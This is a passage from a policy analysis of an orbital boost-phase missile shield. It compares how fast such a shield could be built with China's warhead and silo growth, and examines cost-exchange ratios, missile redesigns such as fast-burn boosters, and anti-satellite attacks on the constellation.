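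In the slow case, the first purchase comes after about five years, as in Golden Dome's own timetable, and output then grows as Starlink's did. The build-out takes longer than the 2033 estimate implies because factory work starts only after the tests end.

A shield against all 110 missiles at Hami would take longer in every case. In the fast case, if production started at 4,000 satellites a year and doubled annually, as Davidson and Hadshar's robots do, the builder would have made 28,000 after three years of production, a little under five years after the decision. The last year's output alone would fill about 115 Starships. In the middle case, with production at 2,500 satellites a year, the need for replacements would cap the constellation at 12,500.

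A delay would also lengthen the fast schedule by the largest proportion. If a flight failed and the investigation took six months, that would add a sixth to the three-year build-out but less than a twentieth to the slow one.

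## How fast can rivals add warheads, missiles and decoys?

A shield that took three to eleven years to build would face everything its rival had added in the meantime. The simplest additions are more warheads, more missiles to carry them, and unarmed missiles that draw interceptors away from the armed ones. China's rapid expansion of its nuclear forces since 2020 shows how fast a large industrial state can do this in peacetime.

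### China's warheads since 2020

For most of its nuclear history China kept a small force. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The Pentagon published its first figure in 2020 and counted fewer. Its annual reports to Congress since then give these estimates and projections:

| Report | Warheads | Projection |
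|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | No new estimate | 700 by 2027, 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile roughly tripled from 2020 to mid-2024, rising by about 100 warheads a year, and then levelled off. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024, reflecting a slower rate of production" (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Pentagon did not explain the slowdown. It kept its projection for 2030 but has not repeated the figure of 1,500 since 2022.

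The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit group that tracks nuclear forces, estimated that China had about 320 warheads in 2020, according to Graphic News' *Pentagon says China planning big increase in nuclear arsenal* (2020). FAS researchers put the total at roughly 500 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* and 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*. The latest estimate is 620, in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also sees a slower pace and thinks China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. To pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 75 a year, nearly four times SIPRI's figure for 2025.

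The estimates of China's arsenal are less independent than they look. Kristensen and colleagues get a total above 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. They think the Pentagon made its projection for 2030 by extending the growth from 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it did not. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within ten years, but by its own count the doubling took about two years.

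### The silo fields

Silos are easier to count than warheads because commercial satellites can photograph them. In March 2020 China began building three silo fields for solid-fuel ICBMs in its northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, with silos about three kilometres apart. FAS and other non-governmental researchers revealed the fields about a year later, in 2021. China is also building 30 silos for its older liquid-fuel missile, the DF-5, in the mountains further south.

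The builders made quick progress at first, finishing one underground complex at Hami in late 2022 and another in 2023. But in spring 2024, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. FAS links the covers to American intelligence reports that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. By mid-2026 work continued at all three fields, and Kristensen and colleagues thought the fields might be some years from full operation.

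The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos. FAS searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Korda suggests the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications, which outsiders can't check.

If the Pentagon is right, China dug more than 50 silos a year, filled at least 17 a year, and fielded its first hundred missiles less than six years after breaking ground. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, so the whole process took about ten years. China could presumably move faster if it feared for its deterrent, particularly now that it has the silos.

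### Which step is slowest?

Plutonium is the most discussed limit on how many warheads China can add. China stopped making it for weapons decades ago. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes in weapons or available for them. Kristensen and colleagues think China's stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, which works out to just under 3 kg each. Building many more would require new plutonium production.

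China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu that, by some estimates, could yield 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 more warheads at 3 kg each. The first began running at low power in 2023 and was probably still in testing in early 2025. China describes both as civilian, and some experts consider breeders a very inefficient way to make weapons material. Zhang thinks the supply of fissile material limits China less than people often assume. He also notes that the new force uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, so China does not have to wait for new tests.

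Factories must then shape the plutonium into cores, called pits, and assemble the warheads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that China had also expanded its sites for pits and high explosives since around 2020, at the same time as its silo fields.

The size of an orbital shield depends on the number of missiles it must stop rather than the number of warheads, because an interceptor hits a missile while all its warheads are still on board. China has about 475 launchers for missiles that could reach the continental United States. Its 620 warheads would already be enough for one per launcher, but missiles are scarcer. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon counted 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles. Over the previous year, the number of launchers had risen by 50 while the number of missiles had not changed.

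China can build missiles quickly once a design is in production. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 km, in 2018 and 300 in 2025, an average increase of 40 a year. It estimates that China has 550 of the missiles. CNN found in 2025 that China's missile factories and related sites had grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020. An ICBM is larger and harder to make than a DF-26, but China would start with an existing missile industry, while a builder of orbital interceptors would have to create a new one.

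Trained crews are the hardest limit to measure. A Chinese ICBM brigade has usually operated six to twelve launchers, but the Pentagon lists each new silo field, with up to 120 silos, as a single brigade. In 2023 an anti-corruption campaign removed the Rocket Force's two top officers, and Xi replaced them with men from the navy and air force. Kristensen and colleagues doubt Xi would hand many warheads to such a force in peacetime. SIPRI believes China has deployed only about 34 warheads, with the rest in storage.

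### Was China responding to missile defence?

China's six years are a good measure of response time only if China was responding to something like a shield. Golden Dome cannot have been the original cause, because construction began almost five years before Trump's order. The earlier American defences that followed the 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty are a more likely cause.

Zhang argues that China sizes its force against whichever country it considers its main adversary. Its leaders built the force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and stopped expanding it when they judged that it could do so. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main threat. They worried that American strikes could destroy most of their missiles and American defences could stop the rest, so missile defence was only half of their concern. Because Zhang draws on Chinese-language sources that Western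 scholars seldom use, his account is better evidence of motive than inferences from silo counts.

Other writers think missile defence explains less of China's nuclear expansion. Kristensen and colleagues list it as one of half a dozen motives, including a better balance between silos and mobile launchers, higher readiness, improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals, and prestige. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, calls the expansion at least partly a response to worsening relations, American missile defence and American nuclear doctrine. Some US officials think that China wants parity, or wants to coerce its neighbours. Parity looks doubtful, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. Coercion is more plausible, because a force that can survive an attack would also give China more freedom to threaten others.

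The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that AI would help the United States find and destroy their missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). This newer worry can't explain a decision taken in 2015, but because it is unrelated to interceptors, it gives China a reason to continue even if Golden Dome stalls.

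Missile defence seems to have been one of several important causes of China's buildup, even though the American defence was tiny. China could overwhelm the 44 existing American interceptors with missiles from the silos at Hami alone. China took more than a decade to decide on its response, but that is little evidence of how it would react to thousands of interceptors passing overhead.

### Loading stored warheads

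Russia and the United States could respond faster by taking warheads out of storage and putting them on missiles that have room for more. Russia has a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads and the United States about 3,700, but each deploys only about 1,800. The New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counted by the treaty's own rules, until it expired on 5 February 2026.

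Many of Russia's stored warheads are for short-range weapons and would not fit on long-range missiles. But loading the others onto existing missiles needs no new plutonium, silos or motors. The time depends on how quickly crews can open each missile and change its payload. For a few hundred missiles, it would probably take from months to a few years. China has fewer spare warheads, and its DF-31 missiles probably carry one each.

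Extra warheads don't force the defender to add interceptors, but they mean that more warheads arrive each time an interceptor misses. If interceptors work 80% of the time and each of the 110 missiles at Hami is shot at once, about 22 missiles would get through. If each missile carried three warheads instead of one, 66 warheads would arrive instead of 22. To get back to 22, the defender would need a second shot at about five of every six missiles, which would take 83% more satellites.

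### Unarmed missiles and provocation launches

Soviet scientists studying ways to beat Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s suggested building cheap ICBMs with crude guidance and no warhead. The balloons that confuse a midcourse defence don't work during boost, because they are still packed inside the missile. But a missile without a warhead looks the same as an armed one during boost, because an interceptor's sensors detect only the exhaust.

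Unarmed missiles are not limited by the supply of plutonium and pits, and they do not have to be accurate. Each still needs a motor and a launcher, so it costs a good part of what a real missile does. Old missiles could do the job more cheaply. China has retired the original DF-31, which could not reach the continental United States from its bases, but any that still work would look like armed missiles for the minute or two in which the shield has to act. Silos that are empty or hold unarmed missiles would also help against a disarming strike, because the attacker would have to aim at every silo that might hold a weapon.

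These missiles would have to rise at almost the same moment as the armed ones, before fresh interceptors replaced those that had fired. The Pentagon reported that China practised launching missiles together in December 2024, when it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. Lair and colleagues also describe an attack in which crews would fire silo missiles first, and mobile launchers farther along the satellites' path would fire as the emptied part of the constellation passed over them. The shield's builder could reduce this gap by spreading its satellites over more orbits.

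A rival could also try to use up interceptors in peacetime. Lair and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets, small research rockets that do not reach orbit, with boosters made to resemble the first stage of a DF-31. A shield that fired almost automatically would be especially easy to fool.

This would wear down a large constellation slowly. If China launched one such rocket every week and each drew two interceptors, the shield would lose 104 interceptors a year. A constellation of 5,000 already loses about 1,000 a year to old age, so the builder would need about 10% more replacements. Each pair of interceptors would cost $8.6 million at the lowest published prices and $44 million at CBO's, and China would spend less than the builder if each rocket cost less than the pair it drew. The builder would probably not shoot at single launches, since shooting down a research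 rocket over China would be an attack on China. But then its commanders would have to decide within seconds how many launches count as a war.

### The Nitze test

Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed in 1985 that the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition meant that adding to the defence must cost less than a rival would spend to overcome the addition. A defence that fails this test gives the rival a reason to build more missiles. Analysts express the comparison as a cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends.

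If China adds one silo missile at Hami, the shield needs about 250 more satellites, because only one in 250 is within reach at any moment. The table gives the cost of one shot at the extra missile. Interceptors last about five years, so the last column covers four sets over 20 years.

| Assumption about the interceptors | Satellites | Price each, in orbit | First set | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
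| Lowest price, Falcon 9 launch | 248 | $4.3 million | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Lowest price, launch at $500 per kg | 248 | $1.7 million | $410 million | $1.6 billion |
| The same, but flying at 6 km per second | 113 | $2.2 million | $250 million | $1.0 billion |
| CBO's price | 248 | $22 million | $5.5 billion | $22 billion |
| Pimpale's price for AI-made interceptors | 248 | $200,000 | $50 million | $200 million |

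Nobody outside China knows what a DF-31 and its silo cost, but the American Sentinel missile gives a useful upper limit. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that about 650 Sentinels would cost about $141 billion, or a little over $200 million each, including rebuilt silos and control centres. At that price, the defender would spend about five dollars for every dollar the attacker spent, assuming the lowest interceptor price and launch on today's rockets. A Chinese missile price of $100 million is a guess, but more plausible, and would raise the ratio to about eleven to one. The silo would also last for decades, and its missile would not need replacing every five years as the interceptors would.

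The same arithmetic shows why Canavan and Teller judged Brilliant Pebbles cost-effective. With their 600-second window, the extra satellites needed for one more SS-18 would cost about $14 million, excluding launch costs, at the price Lair and colleagues use. If the interceptor has to arrive before the missile's motors stop, the extra satellites would cost $96 million.

Several things could turn the result in the defender's favour:

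- **Cheap launch and faster interceptors.** Together they bring the first set down to $250 million, close to the price of a Sentinel. Replacements then push the total to four or five times that price.
- **Very cheap interceptors.** At Pimpale's $200,000, the first set costs less than almost any ICBM. But even if that price were achievable, a rival with similar factories would pay less for its missiles too.
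- **A disarming strike.** If 95% of the silos were destroyed before launch, one more silo would add only a twentieth of a surviving missile, on average. The shield would need about 12 more satellites, costing some $53 million, plus the warheads aimed at the silo. This is the strongest case for the defender, but it fails if China launches on warning. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.
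- **Missiles in the wrong place.** The densest field sets the size of the constellation. A new silo at Yulin, roughly 1,300 km from Hami, would face satellites that the builder had already paid for, so China would have to put its extra missiles where it has the most already.
- **A poorer rival.** With an economy about 15 times as large, the United States could lose an exchange with Russia at eleven to one and still spend a smaller share of its income. It could not do that against China.

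Nitze's test compares costs, but a race also depends on speed. If every Starlink satellite launched in 2025 had been an interceptor, they would have covered about 12 more missiles at Hami, fewer than the 17 a year that China has apparently been loading into its silos. Because interceptors wear out, the same launch rate could never cover more than about 60 missiles there, and Hami already has 110 silos. If the missiles still burned for 190 seconds, a tenfold increase in launches would raise that limit to about 600, more than the number of launchers China now has for missiles that can reach the continental United States.

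## Can missiles be redesigned to escape interception during boost?

The ceiling of about 600 missiles at Hami holds only if China's missiles still burn for 190 seconds. The builder decides how fast its interceptors fly, but China can shrink the window for interception without adding missiles. It can change how long its missiles burn, when they release their warheads and which route they take.

### Fast-burn boosters

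A fast-burn booster is a missile that finishes burning in roughly 100 seconds or less. An ICBM has to reach about 7 km per second. A solid-fuel missile that does so in three minutes averages about 4 g of acceleration, and one that does so in 100 seconds averages about 7 g. Designers can get the extra thrust by giving the solid fuel more surface to burn on. The missile then moves faster while it is still in thick air, so it needs a stronger body and more heat protection. Because these add weight, the missile must be larger or carry a smaller payload.

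Published estimates of the weight penalty for a shorter burn are small. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote in a 1990 reply to Canavan and Teller that a single-warhead missile burning for 100 seconds would weigh 5% more than a normal one. Garwin opposed orbital interceptors, but his figures have proved accurate. He put the burn time of the Soviet Topol missile at 180 seconds, and Russian data on a space rocket built from it later showed 186 seconds.

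Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe missiles with a shorter boost phase. A report prepared for the Fletcher Panel, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate Reagan's programme, concluded that a missile could finish boosting and release all its warheads within 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20% of its payload. Their table includes a version of the American MX missile that burns out after 50 seconds at an altitude of 90 km, where the real one took 180 seconds and reached 200 km. A fast-burning version of Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile, would have weighed 22 tonnes instead of 19. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also thought that designers could cut the boost phase to about a minute. These are all paper designs, and no state is known to have fielded such a missile, though no state has yet faced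 a defence that would make it worthwhile.

At Hami, cutting the burn from 190 seconds to 100 shortens the interceptor's window from 160 seconds to 70. An interceptor that flies at 4 km per second can then reach 280 km instead of 640. By the sizing formula, the number of satellites needed per missile rises from about 250 to about 1,200. Covering all 110 silos would need about 130,000 satellites, roughly twelve times as many as Starlink has.

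Even that figure is too low, because the formula ignores altitude. A missile that burns out sooner does so at a lower altitude. If Garwin's missile stopped burning at 130 km, an interceptor from a 300 km orbit would use much of its range descending, so the shield would need about 1,800 satellites per missile. Against the 60-second design, no number of satellites would be enough, because with a 30-second release time the interceptor could fly only 120 km, and a missile that burned out at 90 km would be 210 km below it. Bethe and colleagues add that a homing interceptor could not hit a missile that finished burning inside the atmosphere, because friction with the air would blind its sensors.

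China could force the builder to add satellites without replacing every missile, but it would have to replace more than a fifth of them. A constellation of 27,319 satellites, enough for one shot at each of the 110 present missiles, has about 23 interceptors close enough to catch a missile with a 100-second boost. The builder could assign those 23 to the fast missiles and the rest to the slow ones. Each fast missile beyond the first 23 or so would require about 1,200 more satellites.

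Converting the whole field would cost China far less than the extra satellites would cost the builder. At the lowest published price of $4.3 million per satellite in orbit, the 103,000 extra satellites would cost about $440 billion. If a Chinese missile costs $100 million, which is a guess, 110 replacements at 5% more each would cost under $12 billion. Even if China spent another $30 billion developing the new missile, the builder would still pay more than ten times as much. At the $200,000 per interceptor that Pimpale hopes for, the extra satellites would cost about $21 billion, but the builder would have to pay that again every five years.

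Faster-burning missiles would also weaken a shield meant only to stop missiles that survive a disarming strike. A constellation of 5,000 satellites could take two shots at each of ten ordinary missiles launched from Hami. If the missiles finished boosting in 100 seconds, only about four interceptors would be within reach, enough for two shots at each of two missiles.

*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a Heritage Foundation paper that defended Reagan's programme, objected that fast-burn missiles would cost billions, take very long to field and carry fewer warheads. It added that a missile releasing its payload at low altitude would lose the benefit of light decoys, because the air would slow them. The decoy objection is sound, but a designer can partly avoid the problem. In the fast-burning MX design, several small carriers take the warheads and decoys up to 110 km, where the air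 is much thinner, during the ten seconds after burnout. Losing a fifth of the payload also seems worthwhile for a state that would otherwise expect to lose most of its missiles.

Some supporters of interceptors accepted that redesigned missiles would be much harder to stop. *Threat modernization in the near term*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that fast-burn missiles could halve the interceptors' effectiveness and that releasing warheads earlier could roughly halve it again. Combined with mobile missiles or smaller launch areas, these changes would cut the number of available interceptors about 20-fold. The defence might then cost as much as the missiles it faced.

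### Separate motors and early release

A normal bus is a good target for an interceptor because it may still hold several warheads. If every warhead has its own small motor, they can all leave together as soon as the main motors stop, and an interceptor that arrives afterwards can hit only one of them. Russia tested this arrangement in September 2017. Lair and colleagues name the missile as a Topol-M, but the Russian analysis they cite describes a Yars. They also report that some analysts think China's DF-61, which appeared in a 2025 parade, has separate motors. Those analysts infer this from the way China names its missiles, which is weak evidence.

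Wright describes a more drastic version. The Russian Yars-M reportedly replaces the missile's last stage with a separate propulsion unit for each warhead, so the missile splits while it is still gaining speed. If a missile at Hami with three equal stages and three warheads split this way after two-thirds of its 190-second burn, the shield would need about 640 satellites per missile to hit it before the split, or about 750 to target the three small rockets afterwards. Either number is roughly two and a half to three times the requirement for an ordinary missile. The design reduces payload because each warhead needs its own engine and guidance, but neither Wright nor Lair and colleagues estimate by how much.

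Simpler methods also shorten the time a missile needs to release its warheads after burnout. A missile with one warhead can set its course with the booster and release the warhead at once. One with several warheads can release them together, without aiming each separately, so that they scatter around a single large target such as a city. Engineers have developed ways to release warheads while the last stage is still burning. A rival could also add small rocket-powered decoys that leave the missile late in the boost phase.

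### Manoeuvres and lower flight paths

A missile can also swerve. The interceptor aims at a point ahead of the missile, and each change of course moves that point, so the interceptor must burn fuel to correct its path. It fails if the fuel runs out. Wright's kill vehicle carries enough fuel to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second. By his equations, if evasive manoeuvres raised the requirement to 3.5 km per second, the kill vehicle's fuelled weight would rise from 95 kg to about 170 kg, and the whole satellite's from 715 kg to about 1,300 kg. Manoeuvring also reduces the missile's range or payload, but a rival might be able to add some manoeuvres by changing only the guidance software.

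A depressed trajectory is flatter and lower than a missile's usual path. It shortens the flight and gives ground radars less time to see the warheads, which makes it most useful for submarines that fire from close by. It also reduces the missile's range and exposes it to more heat and stress.

Flying lower does little by itself to help a missile escape orbital interceptors. If a missile that burns for 190 seconds burned out at 100 km instead of 200 km, the shield would need only about 8% more satellites. Flying lower helps much more when the booster also burns fast. For a missile that burns for 100 seconds, lowering burnout from 130 km to 80 km would raise the number of satellites needed from about 1,800 to about 2,800, and the missile would spend its whole burn in air that could blind the interceptor.

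### Around the world or over the South Pole

A normal ICBM fired from Russia or China climbs to more than 1,000 km and approaches the United States from the north. A fractional orbital bombardment system instead puts its warhead into a low orbit and fires a braking rocket to bring it down before it completes one circuit. The warhead can come from any direction, and an observer cannot tell where it will land until it brakes. The system carries less payload than a normal ICBM because it has to reach nearly 8 km per second and carry the braking rocket, and it is usually less accurate.

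The Soviet Union kept 18 missiles of this kind in silos at Baikonur from 1969 until the early 1980s, each with a single warhead. China tested a related idea in July 2021, when a rocket sent a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the upper atmosphere, around the world to land in China. President Putin says Russia's Sarmat has the range to reach the United States over the South Pole, which would let it attack from the south without entering orbit. After several failures, Sarmat completed its second successful test in May 2026.

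These routes avoid the north-facing radars and the interceptors in Alaska and California, which the United States placed to meet warheads coming over the Arctic and the Pacific. A low orbit also keeps the warhead below a ground radar's horizon for longer. But infrared satellites still detect the launch, and the missile must still rise from its silo. Its heading hardly changes how many orbital interceptors are within reach, because they pass over the silo whichever way it turns. The missile may even burn for longer, because it needs extra speed to enter orbit. Russia plans to put Sarmat in the existing fields at Dombarovsky and Uzhur, whose positions are well known. Lair and colleagues list the ability to stop a southern attack among the real advantages of a boost-phase shield. A southern route would therefore help Russia against today's defences but not against a working shield in orbit.

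### Weapons that do not fly like missiles

Cruise missiles would escape the shield entirely because they are small, jet-powered aircraft that fly close to the ground and never enter space. In 1984 Bethe and colleagues expected both superpowers to make sea-launched cruise missiles a major part of their nuclear forces once orbital defences were in prospect. Both already knew how to build these missiles.

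A subsonic cruise missile takes three or four hours to cover 3,000 km, and the ship, submarine or bomber carrying it has to survive long enough to get within that range. Speed matters less for retaliation than for a surprise attack, so a slow weapon can still deter. But bombers at their bases and submarines in port would be among the first targets of a disarming strike. The defender could also use radars, fighters and ground-based interceptors, which are more familiar technology than orbital interceptors, though it would need them along thousands of kilometres of coast. Trump's order for Golden Dome covered cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones.

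Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. At 100 km per hour it would need about three days to travel 7,000 km. Nothing in orbit could shoot it, although the underwater drones that Pimpale imagines for tracking submarines might find it.

Smuggling a bomb into a port or across a border requires no missile, but it is a poor basis for deterrence. Before a war, a government would have to place its weapons abroad, where it might lose control of them or another state might find them. Otherwise it would have to try to move them after borders had closed. A bomb cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and revealing the bomb would prompt a search. Smuggling matters more as a reason for the shield's owner to doubt its own safety.

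Cruise missiles and drones limit what the shield could achieve even if every interceptor worked. A builder that wanted to disarm Russia would have to stop these weapons too, and Russia could build more of them while the builder was launching satellites.

### How long a redesign would take

Past programmes give a rough idea of how long a rival would take to field a new missile. The table shows the time from the government's go-ahead to the first missiles on duty.

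| Missile | Go-ahead | First flight | First on duty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I (United States) | 1958 | 1961 | 1962 | Under 5 years |
| MX (United States) | 1979 | 1983 | 1986 | About 7 years |
| Topol-M (Russia) | 1993 | 1994 | 1997 | Under 5 years |
| Sarmat (Russia) | 2011 | 2022 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 15 years |

Topol-M is the closest precedent for a redesign, since it reportedly burned much faster than Topol to complicate missile defences, but its designers had a head start because they began work under the Soviet Union. Minuteman shows how quickly an alarmed state with money can deploy missiles. The United States had 800 in silos by mid-1965, less than three years after the first went on duty. Sarmat is probably a poor guide to how long China would need for a solid-fuel missile, because it is a large liquid-fuel missile from a strained industry.

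A state that already makes solid-fuel ICBMs could plausibly field its first fast-burn missiles in five to seven years. Separate warhead motors might take three to six years, and less for Russia, which has already flown them. New flight paths and manoeuvres might take a year or two of software work and test flights. These estimates are judgements, and the shortest assume that the first flights go well. China could put the new missiles in its existing silos if they fit. At 17 missiles a year, the slowest loading rate consistent with the Pentagon's figures for its silos, China would convert a fifth of the Hami silo field in about a year and a half and the whole field in six or seven years.

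A completely new missile would therefore be ready too late to counter a shield built in three years, at about the same time as one built in six, and well before one built in eleven. Starting early would help a rival. A redesign that began when Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025 would produce its first missiles between 2030 and 2032, while a shield of 5,000 interceptors could hardly be in orbit before 2033 at Starlink's pace. Rivals also have reasons to begin without proof that a shield is coming, since a fast-burn missile remains useful for decades.

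### The defender's replies

The builder can shorten its release time or use faster interceptors. The table shows how many satellites the formula requires for each missile at Hami, with no correction for height.

| Interceptor speed | Release time | 190-second missile | 100-second missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km per second | 30 s | 248 | 1,181 |
| 4 km per second | 15 s | 209 | 824 |
| 6 km per second | 30 s | 113 | 555 |
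| 6 km per second | 15 s | 95 | 384 |
| 8 km per second | 30 s | 64 | 321 |

Saving 15 seconds cuts the requirement by 30% against a fast missile, compared with 16% against a slower one. Satellites would also detect a fast missile earlier because it climbs above the clouds sooner, perhaps by eight seconds for a 100-second burn, but they would still need time to track it.

Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites needed but increase their total weight. Covering one missile that boosts for 100 seconds takes about 840 tonnes of satellites with interceptors that fly at 4 km per second, 1,020 tonnes at 6 and 1,740 tonnes at 8. Covering a missile that boosts for 190 seconds takes 177 tonnes at 4 km per second. If launches were very cheap, a builder could use heavier satellites with faster interceptors and make fewer than half as many. It would still need more than twice as many as it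 had planned for the 190-second missile.

The builder could also keep trying to intercept after the motors stop. This helps a lot against missiles that release their warheads slowly, but is nearly worthless against those that use separate motors or release their warheads early. Canavan calculated that orbital interceptors could efficiently remove about half the warheads in an attack by heavy missiles. The next 30% would take twice the effort per warhead, and removing another 10% could require doubling the constellation. *Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities*, another Los Alamos report, estimated that about a quarter of the warheads on heavy missiles would get through and that mobile missiles with a single warhead should also penetrate early defences. After burnout, warheads aimed at the United States already have the speed to get there. Hitting the bus that releases them may spoil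 their aim, which matters if the target is a silo but much less if it is a city.

Because the builder must constantly replace its satellites, it can make each generation better than the last. The Reagan programme planned for such upgrades. OTA described a second phase with lighter, faster interceptors, and judged that even on very optimistic assumptions it would begin around 2000, five years after the first. Upgrades like these could keep pace with a rival that cut its missiles' burn time from 190 seconds to about 150, but no plausible rocket-powered interceptor could catch a missile that burned out after 50 seconds inside the atmosphere.

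Lasers could in principle still intercept redesigned missiles during boost, because their beams arrive almost instantly. Bethe and colleagues calculated that 300 satellites with 25-megawatt lasers and perfect 10-metre mirrors could destroy the 1,400 ICBMs the Soviet Union had at the time, if its only countermeasure was to toughen the missiles' skins. The Pentagon then hoped to demonstrate a two-megawatt laser by 1987. No state has put a laser of close to 25 megawatts in orbit.

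## Can rivals destroy the constellation or deny it its orbits?

A rival that has no time to field a new missile could instead attack the interceptors in orbit, in some cases with anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) it already has. An ASAT is any weapon that destroys, damages or blinds satellites.

### Opening a gap

An attacker has to destroy only the interceptors that will be within reach of its launch site when it launches. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, according to Scoles. An attacker would therefore need to destroy, on average, only two of the 1,900 before launching a missile.

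A shield of 5,000 interceptors has about 20 within reach of the Hami silo field at any moment. Each stays within reach for a little over two minutes on average, so about nine new ones arrive every minute. To open a three-minute gap in coverage, China would have to destroy about 46 satellites, or about 255 if the shield had the 27,319 satellites needed for all 110 silos. Both numbers are just under 1% of the constellation, so an attacker who fired twice at each target would need about two weapons for every hundred satellites in orbit.

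The satellites' paths are predictable, so the attacker can choose its targets in advance. If the constellation went no further north than Hami, the satellites would cross the missile field there heading almost due east, and China could put its weapons in the deserts to the west. A near-polar constellation like the one CBO costed would approach from the north and south, so some weapons would have to reach over Mongolia.

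### The 40-to-1 estimate

The best-known cost comparison comes from Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that invented Brilliant Pebbles. *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed 1990) considered anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) that would use small rockets to fly straight up and hit a satellite with a non-nuclear homing warhead. Because an ASAT does not have to reach orbit, it can reach a height of 500 km with a rocket capable of about 3.5 km per second, whereas putting a satellite into orbit at that height takes about 9.7. The ASAT's rocket therefore weighs only about seven times its payload.

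Roger Speed compared what the United States would lose with what the Soviet Union would spend. If S is the price of an interceptor in orbit, A is the price of an ASAT, and β is the fraction of interceptors within reach of the missiles, the cost ratio is

S ÷ (β × A).

He put S at $2 million and A at $0.5 million, double his own estimate of the ASAT's price. He took β as 10%, which includes interceptors that would arrive after the motors stopped and could hit only the bus. These values give a ratio of 40 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If interceptors had to strike during boost, β would fall to 1 or 2% and the ratio would rise to between 200 and 400 to 1. He also assumed that every ASAT hits; if half missed, the ratios would halve.

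The fraction β matters only when the attacker wants a gap at one chosen moment. In a war of attrition, where one side keeps shooting satellites down and the other keeps replacing them, the ratio is S ÷ A, or 4 to 1.

ASATs today probably cost much more than Speed assumed, as Lair and colleagues point out. The table repeats his calculation for Hami, where one interceptor in 248 is within reach, using an ASAT price of $30 million. That is roughly the price of the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, an earlier version of which destroyed a satellite in 2008. China's weapons may well cost less.

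| Assumption | Interceptor in orbit | ASAT | Attacker's advantage, opening a gap | Attacker's advantage, attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 1990 | $2 million | $0.5 million | 40 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Lowest published price | $4.3 million | $30 million | 36 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| CBO's price | $22 million | $30 million | 180 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Pimpale's price for AI-made interceptors | $0.2 million | $30 million | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 150 |

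Opening a gap in the constellation still looks cheap at any interceptor price that engineers have defended, but destroying the whole constellation no longer does. A rival that tried to shoot it down satellite by satellite with weapons at SM-3 prices would spend more than the builder, and would lose quickly if Pimpale's price were achievable.

### Can the satellites defend themselves?

An interceptor that detected an attack could move, though both it and the ASAT following it would need extra fuel. Speed argued that the ASAT's homing vehicle would probably weigh several times less than the satellite it was chasing, and so would need less fuel to steer. He expected large Soviet radars to detect the interceptor's change of course in time to redirect the ASAT.

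Decoys are the stronger defence. A satellite under attack could change course slightly while releasing 30 balloons, and an ASAT that could not tell them apart would have one chance in 31 of hitting the satellite. Speed calculated that, at his prices and with 10% of the interceptors taking part, the two sides would break even at about 45 one-pound (0.45 kg) decoys per satellite. If each interceptor carried about 110 decoys, half of those taking part would survive an attack of equal cost. For 70% to survive with sturdier 1 kg decoys, each would need 2,800, which is far too many to be practical.

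An attacker with time to spare can fire a cheap dummy to make a satellite release its decoys, then wait. In the thin air of low orbit, light balloon decoys slow down faster than a heavy satellite, so radar can pick out the real one within days or weeks, and a second weapon can then attack it. An attacker could even do this years before a war, leaving the satellites without decoys when they needed them.

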